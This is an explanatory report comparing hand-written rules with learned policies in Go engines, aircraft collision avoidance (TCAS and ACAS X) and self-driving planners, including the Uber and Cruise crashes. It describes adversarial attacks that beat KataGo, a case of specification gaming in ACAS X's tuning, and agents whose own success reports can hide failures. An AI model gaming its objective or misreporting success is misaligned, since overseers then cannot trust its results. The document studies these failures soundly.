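Ordinary tests sample situations roughly as they arise, whereas an opponent looks for the ones a policy handles worst. By 2022 KataGo, a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself, was far better than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other networks solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training it. These attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo, even when it searched far enough ahead to be superhuman, but they lost to amateurs.

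Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat a version of the Go program KataGo that didn't look ahead. The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was in front. They then added a hand-written rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The attack stopped working, and KataGo played about as well as before. But a new attacker, trained against the protected program, exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. Human experts can learn this method and beat superhuman programs with it.

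Researchers then tried to remove the weakness by training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested a version of KataGo whose training included examples of the ring attack. This version never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, which took 8% of the computing power used for the defence, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same attack. Neither nine alternating rounds of attack and defence nor a different type of network produced a secure program. By contrast, people can easily explain to a beginner how to defend against the attack.

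*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a similar vulnerability in a program that had learned small poker games by self-play. Taking away moves chosen by an adversary did about 2.3 times as much damage as taking away moves at random. Random tests can therefore make a learned policy look much safer than it would be against someone trying to make it fail.

People can exploit hand-written programs too. Criminals search ordinary software for bugs, and a trader who had worked out the selling program's 9% rule could have predicted how fast it would sell. The clearer difference is in how faults are repaired. The researchers could state what was wrong with passing early, so one rule removed that fault completely, though it did not prevent the attack that came next. Training on examples of the ring attack protected KataGo against those examples, but not against close variants. A hand-written rule might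 also stop ring attacks, but its author would first have to define in code when a ring-shaped group is in danger.

### Triggers, warnings and typical course

Learned policies and hand-written rules differ more in what people can see before a failure and what a repair achieves than in what triggers the failure. The table describes tendencies, and there are exceptions, such as the A330's fault, which gave no useful warning for years.

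| | Hand-written rules | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A case the authors left out, a false input, or a change to connected code | A setting that separates the intended goal from one that matched it in training, a small change in the input, a weak grader, or an opponent who searches for faults |
| Warning signs | Often visible but ignored, such as Knight's e-mails or the tribunal decisions on Robodebt | Often absent from ordinary scores, as in CoinRun's training levels, and sometimes hidden by an agent's own report of success |
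| Typical course | The same error whenever the condition recurs, until someone changes the rule | Errors that look unrelated, or skilful progress towards the wrong result; retraining removes known examples but may leave close variants |

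## Did replacing hand-written collision-avoidance rules make flying safer?

The systems compared so far did different jobs, which may explain some of the differences in how they failed. Collision avoidance between aircraft allows a cleaner comparison. TCAS, the system airliners carry today, follows hand-written rules, while its intended successor, ACAS X, uses an optimised policy. In 2013 the developers of ACAS X ran both systems through the same simulated encounters, with the same sensors, possible advisories and model of pilots' reactions, so almost any difference in the results came from how each system chose its advice.

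ACAS X did much better in these simulations. We don't yet know whether it makes real flying safer, because no airliner was using it in ordinary service by January 2026.

### How TCAS chooses an advisory

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System is the last safeguard when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and works out their distance, altitude and approximate direction from the replies. A "traffic advisory" warns the pilots that another aircraft is close. A "resolution advisory" tells them how to avoid it, for example by descending at 1,500 feet per minute.

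TCAS detects a threat by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed, and by making a similar calculation for altitude (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*). For example, two aircraft 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 360 knots are 30 seconds from meeting. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, puts the time threshold for advice at 15 seconds at low altitude, rising to 35 seconds at high altitude.

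TCAS then chooses a manoeuvre. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example in which the aircraft must pass at least 400 feet apart vertically. TCAS projects what would happen if the pilots began a standard climb or a standard descent after a five-second delay, and picks the direction that gives more separation, in this case down. It then tests four advisories of increasing strength: climb no faster than 500 feet per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and descend at 2,500 feet per minute. It gives the pilots the weakest advisory that achieves 400 feet of separation, which here is to descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

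These projections assume that the other aircraft will fly in a straight line at a constant speed. Real aircraft turn and level off, and sensors make errors, so engineers added many more rules about when TCAS should withhold, strengthen or reverse its advice. The standard that defines these rules runs to 744 pages of state diagrams. By 2010, according to Kochenderfer and colleagues, it contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost", much like those Clancey found in MYCIN.

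### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

A computer calculates ACAS X's advice from a model of how aircraft and pilots tend to behave and a penalty for each outcome. For vertical manoeuvres, the model describes each situation with five quantities: the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the advisory already in force, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It gives a probability for each situation that could come next, allowing for random changes in the other aircraft's vertical speed and for pilots who respond sooner or later than usual.

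A problem of this form is called a Markov decision process, which means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation and the action taken. The expected cost C of an advisory is:

C(s, a) = k(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, b)

Here s is the present situation, a is the advisory (which can be "no advisory"), and k is the immediate cost. P is the probability that the next situation will be s′, and the sum covers every possible next situation. The last term is the cost of the best advisory b available in s′. A near collision has a very high cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a much lower one.

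Suppose ACAS X assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near collision and 100 to an advisory (these figures are invented). If the risk of a near collision is 2% without an advisory and 0.2% with one, the expected penalty is 200 without an advisory and 100 + 20 = 120 with one, so ACAS X should issue the advisory. If the risks are 0.5% and 0.05%, the expected penalties are 50 and 105, so it should not. The real calculation is longer because if ACAS X issues no advisory now, it can still issue one a moment later.

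The computer solves the problem by dynamic programming. It starts at the moment of closest approach, when it is clear whether the aircraft have nearly collided, and works backwards one step at a time. This produces a table of the expected penalty for every advisory at every point on a grid of situations. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), one of several attempts to prove properties of ACAS X mathematically, describes how the system interpolates between the grid points.

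The exact situation is uncertain in flight, so ACAS X averages each advisory's penalty over several possible situations, weighted by how likely each is. It then adds further penalties that engineers set by hand, for instance to discourage descents near the ground, and issues the advisory with the lowest total.

### One encounter, two sets of advice

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) shows the effect of this difference in an encounter modelled on a common type of real one. One aircraft is descending to the altitude where it will level off. Another, which has no collision-avoidance system, is climbing across its path at a right angle and then also levels off.

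TCAS first tells the pilots to descend through the other aircraft's altitude. This advice fits a straight-line prediction, in which the other aircraft keeps climbing and passes overhead. When the other aircraft levels off, TCAS tells the pilots to climb instead. It then tells them to level off, and doesn't announce that the conflict is over until well after the aircraft have passed each other.

ACAS X waits slightly longer and issues a single instruction to level off, which the pilots had intended to do anyway. Waiting helps because it may soon become clear what the other aircraft will do, a benefit that a straight-line prediction can't represent. Katz and colleagues describe the same effect in a map of ACAS X's advice. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height and still some way apart, the best choice is often to wait and see which one ends up higher.

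Maps like this partly make up for the table itself being unreadable. Holland and colleagues plotted both systems' advice against altitude and time, and used the plots to find out why ACAS X did worse than TCAS in some cases. The plots also show that two level aircraft meeting head-on with 500 feet between them always trigger TCAS but not ACAS X.

### The results

Holland and colleagues measured safety with the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision when a collision-avoidance system is fitted, divided by the probability when it isn't. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues put the chance of an actual collision in such a case at less than one in ten.

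The total risk ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, which is 59% lower. The table converts these ratios into cases for every 10,000 near collisions that would happen if no aircraft had either system.

| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions that the system failed to prevent | 190 | 67 |
| Near collisions that the system caused | 162 | 81 |
| Total | 360 | 148 |

(The published parts for TCAS add up to 352, not 360, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

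Both the hand-written rules and the optimised system that replaced them prevent far more near collisions than they cause. Either can cause one by sending an aircraft into the path of another that would have missed it. The hand-written rules caused almost as many near collisions as they failed to prevent. The optimised system causes about half as many as the rules did, but these make up more than half of the near collisions that remain.

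ACAS X also alerted pilots less often than TCAS. The reduction is 59% in the abstract and summary table of the 2013 paper but 50% in the results section, with no explanation for the difference. Disruptive alerts, which tell pilots to start a climb or descent, fell by 28%. Fewer alerts can improve safety indirectly because pilots may stop trusting a system that often alerts them unnecessarily, and more than 80% of TCAS alerts come during normal operations.

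Later estimates of the safety gain are smaller. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that a later version of ACAS X also beat TCAS in simulation. But the FAA studies cited in NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) found that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and gave 65% fewer alerts. These studies used different encounters from those used in 2013, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that the 59% reduction in risk was too high a forecast for the finished product, and that the reduction in alerts has held up.

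Mid-air collisions are too rare for accident statistics to show soon whether ACAS X has made flying safer. Katz and colleagues put the current rate at about one mid-air collision involving a passenger or cargo jet per 650 million flight hours. At some 75 million flight hours a year, that is about one collision every nine years. If ACAS X halved the rate, it would take decades of flying to distinguish the improvement from chance.

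### Mistakes in the cost function

The penalties the designers first chose worked poorly. In the first of nine rounds of tuning, ACAS X reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. It also told pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54% more often than TCAS. The first three versions issued fewer alerts overall than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind.

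This was a mild case of specification gaming. The optimiser had solved the problem it was given, but the designers hadn't penalised reversals enough to reflect how confusing they are for a crew. Holland and colleagues raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which amounts to a hand-written rule against reversing twice. In the last round, ACAS X reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

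The team found these faults because they could compare ACAS X with TCAS, replay a database of more than 100,000 real encounters, and have specialists examine hundreds of cases individually. A first attempt at automating a task usually has no existing system to compare against. The decades of work on hand-written rules helped make the optimised policy safe, because ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

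### Pilots and altimeters

Pilots in the 2013 simulations responded in a standard way, but real crews are less consistent. In 2002, for example, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory.

Stroeve, at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), simulated encounters in which pilots responded late, weakly or not at all. How pilots responded affected the risk much more than whether the aircraft carried TCAS or ACAS Xa. In one ACAS Xa encounter, the aircraft passed 450 feet apart vertically when one pilot ignored the advice. When that pilot obeyed but reacted slowly, a new advisory arrived just as the pilot's aircraft was responding to the old one, and the two aircraft nearly collided.

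The same study found that the optimised system, ACAS Xa, was more sensitive to altimeter errors than TCAS. The usual way to allow for these errors is to run a simulation without them and adjust the final separation afterwards. Stroeve put the errors into the simulation, where they could also change the advice given to pilots. In encounters with horizontal turns, this raised the estimated risk of a near collision by 5.6% for TCAS and 63% for ACAS Xa. In encounters where aircraft changed their vertical speed, the increases were 8% and 20%.

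These are percentages of each system's own estimate, and ACAS Xa started from a considerably lower risk in both kinds of encounter. The encounters also weren't weighted by how often they happen, so the percentages don't measure overall risk. But the results raise the possibility, which Stroeve suggests, that the designers had tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the simulations they used to judge it. Hand-written rules can be overtuned too, but Stroeve argues that experts are more likely to notice when a rule has become lopsided, because they can interpret it.

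Equipping more aircraft with a collision-avoidance system may also matter more than which system they carry. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS divides the risk of collision by about 8 if one of the two aircraft carries it, and by about 62 if both do and both crews respond. By that estimate, equipping the second aircraft would remove about 87% of the remaining risk, compared with the 59% that ACAS X removed in the 2013 simulations.

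### Six years against fifteen months

The clearest practical advantage of ACAS X is that engineers can change its behaviour more easily than that of TCAS. Version 7.1 of TCAS made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. The rules in TCAS depend on one another, as they did in Digital's XCON. Kochenderfer and colleagues mention a correction to one part of the logic that became complicated because it unexpectedly affected other parts.

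Holland and colleagues completed their nine rounds of tuning in fifteen months, or about seven weeks per round. In each round they adjusted the penalties, computed a new table, and tested it on every encounter in the set. Updating equipment already in aircraft can be as simple as loading a new table.

The two periods aren't directly comparable, because the six years for TCAS included the validation needed before airlines could use the new version, while the fifteen months ended with a prototype for a test flight. The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009, and RTCA, the American body that sets aviation equipment standards, accepted it in September 2018. Seven years later, no airline was flying with it. European regulators didn't recognise the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus wouldn't fit equipment that they couldn't certify in Europe. In the United States, manufacturers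 can no longer certify new TCAS designs but can keep producing existing ones indefinitely. An optimiser shortens the time engineers need to correct a fault, but regulators and manufacturers still determine when the correction reaches an aircraft.

ACAS X also still uses written rules. Its standard contains 362 algorithms over 489 pages, plus 80 megabytes of tables. According to Stroeve, the standard leaves out the models and the cost function that produced the tables. An equipment maker can look up what ACAS Xa will advise but not the priorities behind the advice.

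### The Washington collision of January 2025

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the accident happened because the authorities had allowed helicopters to fly directly beneath the path of landing airliners and the FAA hadn't acted on repeated reports of close encounters.

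The jet's TCAS worked as designed. It issued a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") 19 seconds before the collision, but never a resolution advisory, which would have told the crew how to manoeuvre. A written rule blocks all resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent, and the jet was below that height 48 seconds before the collision. Its crew had been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they were too busy with the landing to search for the helicopter.

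The altitude limit once had a good reason. With lower limits, aircraft waiting to take off had set off resolution advisories in landing aircraft. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of these false alarms can now be filtered out. Nobody changed the limits, although the reason for them was still on record and had weakened.

ACAS Xa would not have advised a manoeuvre either, because its designers kept the same altitude limits. The NTSB and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where ACAS X originated, simulated the accident with different equipment to find out what might have helped.

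| Change | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, same altitude limits | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, but no advice to manoeuvre |
| TCAS on the jet, advice allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, advice allowed down to 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
| Draft helicopter version of ACAS X on the helicopter, TCAS on the jet, same limits for the jet | Risk more than 50% lower |
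| Traffic display using ADS-B In on the jet | First warning 59 seconds before the collision, but no advice to manoeuvre |

The 59-second warning would have come from better data, not from better logic for choosing manoeuvres. Aircraft with ADS-B broadcast their satellite-derived position and velocity at least once a second, and "ADS-B In" equipment receives such data. The helicopter wasn't broadcasting that night, but ground stations could have relayed its radar position to a suitable receiver. The display would have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", telling the crew where to look and giving them 40 more seconds to do so.

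Better logic would have made a difference only with a lower altitude limit. If the risk with the existing TCAS is 100, lowering the limit to 300 feet brings it below 35, and also replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa brings it below 10. If the true figures are close to these bounds, most of the improvement comes from changing one number in the hand-written rules, and ACAS Xa removes most of the remaining risk. These results apply to one accident and assume that pilots follow every resolution advisory within five seconds. They don't measure how many false alarms a lower limit would cause at busy airports.

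For that reason, the NTSB asked the FAA to study whether lower limits are feasible before requiring them. It also recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. In its analysis of the ALERT Act, a House bill, the NTSB objects that the bill would let a committee decide on fitting ACAS Xa and would not require it on all of those aircraft.

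## Are hand-written driving planners safer than learned ones?

A simulator called nuPlan, which draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, lets researchers compare hand-written and learned driving software as directly as they compared TCAS and ACAS X. In 2023, a hand-written planner beat every learned planner tested against it in nuPlan. By October 2025, a learned planner was slightly ahead in ordinary traffic, but it did much worse than the hand-written one when it had to change lanes in dense traffic. Researchers can't make the same comparison on real roads, because the automated cars with the best crash records and the best-documented crashes mix hand-written and learned parts.

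### Perception, prediction and planning

Many automated driving systems divide the work into three stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of nearby objects, with each one's type, position and speed. Prediction estimates where those objects will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's own path and speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering and braking.

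Engineers can write rules for each stage or train a network to handle that stage. Perception is now almost always learned, because nobody has managed to write rules that reliably pick out a pedestrian in a camera image. The choice between rules and learning therefore mostly concerns prediction and planning. Some newer systems replace the separate stages with a single network that turns camera images into a path.

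### How a hand-written planner chooses a path

The hand-written planner that did so well in 2023 is PDM-Closed, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) describe in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula more than twenty years old:

u = a × (1 − (v/w)ⁿ − (m/s)²)

Here u is the acceleration, a the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, w its target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and m a safety margin. People choose a, w, m and the exponent n by hand. Suppose a is 1 m/s², n is 4, w is 15 m/s and m is 10 metres. A car travelling at 10 m/s with 20 metres of clear road ahead speeds up at 0.55 m/s². If the gap shrinks to 10 metres, the acceleration falls to −0.2 m/s², so the car slows down.

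The formula handles only speed, and Dauner and colleagues found that no single target speed suited every situation. A high one made the car aggressive and a low one left it stuck. PDM-Closed therefore tries several, in five steps:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes the centre line of those lanes.
2. It assumes that every other vehicle and pedestrian will keep its present speed and direction for eight seconds.
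3. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centre line, one metre to the left and one metre to the right.
4. It simulates four seconds of each candidate, using a simple model of how the car responds to its controls.
5. It scores each candidate for obeying traffic rules, making progress and keeping the ride comfortable, and chooses the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

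People wrote every step of PDM-Closed, but not what the car should do in each situation. The computer works that out on the road by comparing candidates, as ACAS X's optimiser did in advance. This comparison accounts for much of the planner's success. In nuPlan's driving test, scored from 0 to 100, the formula alone scored 77 and PDM-Closed scored 92. When the researchers left out the assumption about how other road users would move, PDM-Closed's score fell to 86.

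### Driving well and predicting a driver

nuPlan has two kinds of test. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds and the scene changes according to what the car does. The score covers progress, comfort, speed and how close the car comes to a collision, and causing a crash usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero. In the open-loop test, the simulator replays a recording and measures how closely the planner's eight-second path matches the one the human driver took.

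Dauner and colleagues ran both tests on 1,118 scenarios:

| Planner | Kind | Driving (closed loop) | Predicting the human driver (open loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92 | 42 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Hand-written | 77 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 86 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 82 |

The hand-written planners drove better than all the learned ones but made worse predictions than any of them. Even the basic formula drove better than PlanCNN, the best learned driver in the study.

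One reason for the reversal is that a safe path can differ from the one a person took. In one scenario the Intelligent Driver Model took a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, which gave it a high driving score and a low prediction score. The tests also cover different lengths of time. The prediction test scores an eight-second path, but the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so the rest has no effect on the driving.

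The most important reason is that small errors build up. The learned planners in this study had mostly trained by imitating recordings of human drivers. Those recordings contain few examples of a car half a metre out of position, because human drivers rarely drift that far. Once the planner's own small errors have moved the car, it is in a situation unlike its training data (a form of distribution shift), and its next error is likely to be larger. In one example, PDM-Open began to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually ran off the road.

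PDM-Open also shows how little the prediction test measures safety. Its only inputs are the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, so it has no information about other traffic, yet it got the highest prediction score. Similarly, when the researchers cut a hand-written planner's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its usual value, its prediction score rose from 38 to 48 but its driving score fell from 77 to 54.

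The same team won the 2023 nuPlan competition, against 24 other entries, with a planner that combined the two approaches. In the final version, PDM-Closed supplies the first two seconds of each plan and a network adjusts the rest. The network raised the prediction score from 42 to 84 but had no effect on how the car drove.

### Replacing the simulated traffic

Users of the nuPlan driving test acknowledged a weakness in its simulated traffic. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula on which PDM-Closed is built. They respond only to the vehicle ahead in their own lane, not to a car trying to merge from the next one. A planner might therefore score well because the traffic was unrealistically passive, and a planner built on the same formula might benefit most.

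*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) tested this by replacing the formula that controlled the traffic with SMART, a network trained on recordings of real vehicles. Over eight seconds, SMART's simulated cars were on average 0.75 metres from the real ones, compared with 9.6 metres for the formula's. It then reran a range of planners, including several that didn't exist in 2023. The scores below are for six of them.

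| Planner | Kind | Ordinary scenarios, old traffic | Ordinary scenarios, learned traffic | Hard scenarios, learned traffic | Lane changes, light traffic | Lane changes, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Learned by reinforcement | 93 | 90 | 82 | 69 | 29 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 93 | 89 | 74 | 62 | 46 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 83 | 78 | 63 | 21 | 27 |
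| Intelligent Driver Model | Hand-written | 77 | 77 | 55 | 59 | 53 |
| PlanTF | Learned by imitation | 77 | 72 | 58 | 34 | 42 |
| PlanCNN | Learned by imitation | 70 | 65 | 51 | 56 | 0 |

(Both lane-change columns use the learned traffic.)

In ordinary scenarios, the passive traffic had inflated the scores of learned planners more than those of hand-written ones. When the traffic became realistic, planners trained by imitation lost an average of 5.2 points and hand-written planners lost 2. In the hard scenarios, which involve tight merges and turns across traffic, hand-written planners lost more (4.5 points, against 2.8 for planners trained by imitation). The passive traffic therefore didn't explain PDM-Closed's success in 2023, and PDM-Closed still beat every planner trained purely by imitation.

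The planner that overtook it, CaRL, was trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator. Its training included the results of its own mistakes, so it could learn to recover from them. PDM-Closed also accounts for the effects of its actions, because it simulates each candidate before choosing. On this evidence, whether a planner accounts for those effects matters more than whether it is hand-written.

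CaRL leads by one point in ordinary scenarios and eight in hard ones, but the eight-point lead is hard to interpret. Researchers built the hard set by running PDM-Closed on 100 candidate scenarios of each type and keeping the 20 on which it scored lowest. A planner with different weaknesses would therefore score higher than PDM-Closed on this set even if it were no better overall.

Dense traffic reversed the order again. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that learned planners fail abruptly beyond their limits, while hand-written ones still behave reasonably at a basic level. This fits the drop in CaRL's score from 69 to 29 and in PlanCNN's to zero, but not the results for PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which scored low in light traffic and slightly higher in dense traffic. Each traffic level had only ten scenarios, so one or two crashes could change a score a lot.

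The hand-written planners' scores fell less partly because these planners tended to stay in lane when they found no room to merge. PDM-Closed doesn't change lanes at all. Staying in lane is usually safe, but a car that never changes lanes will often miss its turn. CaRL may have attempted merges because it had trained with the passive traffic, in which other cars leave large gaps. In dense traffic, it scored 66 with the old simulated cars and 29 with the realistic ones.

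These scores combine safety with comfort and progress, so a one-point lead doesn't mean CaRL crashes less often than PDM-Closed. nuPlan also gives every planner a perfect list of the objects around it. On real roads the list contains mistakes, and in two serious crashes much of the harm depended on how hand-written logic handled those mistakes.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

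The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. But the perception software, presumably a trained network, never identified her as a pedestrian. It first labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before labelling her a bicycle. It then changed the label twice more.

Inconsistent labels needn't have been fatal, because the sensors tracked her position throughout. Several design rules turned them into a failure to predict where she was going:

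- Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path.
- It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.
- It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane.
- It assigned pedestrians a destination only if they were near a crosswalk, and Herzberg was not.

Each time the software changed its label for her, it lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. It sometimes predicted that she would stand still and sometimes that she would travel along the next lane, neither of which would put her in the car's path.

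A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the car might just have avoided her if the software had kept her earlier positions and started braking when it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 50 metres from the point of collision, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Another rule, "action suppression", then blocked braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary braking. After that second, the permitted level of braking could no longer prevent a collision. The system was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, and the car hit her at 39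 mph.

At the start of that second, the car was about 22 metres away. Police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres if the brakes acted instantly. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond, the car would have hit her at roughly 20 mph. Pedestrians are much more likely to survive an impact at that speed.

Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

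The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. The written rules could still have played a large role. Uber accepted a one-second delay because it expected an attentive person to step in, much as Boeing had relied on pilots to counter MCAS.

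Uber could fix the rules directly. It changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision was unavoidable. According to Uber, the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber also made other changes, so the improvement may not have come from the rewritten rules alone.

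### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. Learned prediction contributed to the danger before the impact, and the car's response to the impact made her injuries much worse. She was crossing a street against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet.

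Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and published the review with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the review's timings with those in a law firm's report and reached a more critical view. He recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

The car used a deep-learning model to predict how other road users would move. As the pedestrian walked across its lane, the model correctly predicted that she would be clear before the car arrived, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane. Koopman argues that this broke a California rule requiring drivers to take care and slow down as necessary when approaching someone in a crosswalk. A simple written limit on acceleration towards pedestrians would have left the car further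 back and moving more slowly when the Nissan hit her.

The software had also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them. But it checked those paths only against the car's own route, not against each other.

Whether the car could have avoided her is in dispute. According to Exponent, she landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before contact, which was also the latest it could have started braking to avoid her, so it would have had to react instantly. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before contact with the car, so a system that braked for an injured pedestrian in the next lane would have had about 2.1 seconds to respond. Exponent writes that even this reaction might not have prevented the collision, but its timings suggest that it would have. An attentive person probably couldn't have reacted in time, since drivers usually take 2 to 3 seconds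 to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

The car dragged the pedestrian because its software misjudged where it had hit her. After any collision, the software estimated which side of the car had taken the impact and chose a response from a fixed protocol. A frontal collision with a pedestrian required an emergency stop, while a side collision allowed the car to pull over to the edge of the road. The pedestrian was too close to the front for the lidar to detect more than a raised leg, so the software classified the impact as a side collision and the car started to pull over. Even under this rule, the car shouldn't have needed to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the edge of the road.

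The protocol appears to have been hand-written, although the redactions hide its details. Exponent found no software faults, so the protocol seems to have worked as designed. Like MCAS, it acted on a single false reading despite contrary evidence. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then.

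Another automatic check limited the harm. The pedestrian's body had made one rear wheel turn at a different rate from the others. The software classified this as a fault and stopped the car, still without detecting her. According to Koopman, the car could otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise reported a defect in the collision-detection software that could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still.

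In both crashes, hand-written logic made perception errors more harmful. Learned logic might also have failed, since few training recordings would show a person trapped under a car. As with the Knight case, we can't tell from these two crashes how often such rules fail, but they weaken the assumption that the learned part of a mixed system is dangerous and the hand-written part keeps it safe.

### Waymo's record

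The largest body of public evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares the number of crashes they had with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
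|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The 95% reduction means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count that small is imprecise, but if chance were the only source of error, the true reduction would still probably be between 85% and 99%.

The benchmark is a bigger source of uncertainty. It comes from police records and excludes freeways, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This adjustment matters because human crash rates vary widely by location. The benchmark for serious injuries is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Even if the Phoenix rate applied everywhere, Waymo's rate would be almost 90% lower than the human rate. The benchmark for any reported injury also includes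 a correction for crashes that people don't report to the police, and the right size for this correction is uncertain. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, which probably understates Waymo's advantage.

A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), reached similar conclusions from the first 56.7 million miles. It found statistically significant reductions in all three kinds of crash in the table. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo's cars. The mileage data came from Waymo, so the study isn't fully independent of the company.

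In the newer figures, the benefit is smallest for rear-end injury crashes, which fell by only 48% and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so some are cases in which someone else drove into a Waymo car, and no planner, hand-written or learned, can prevent all of those.

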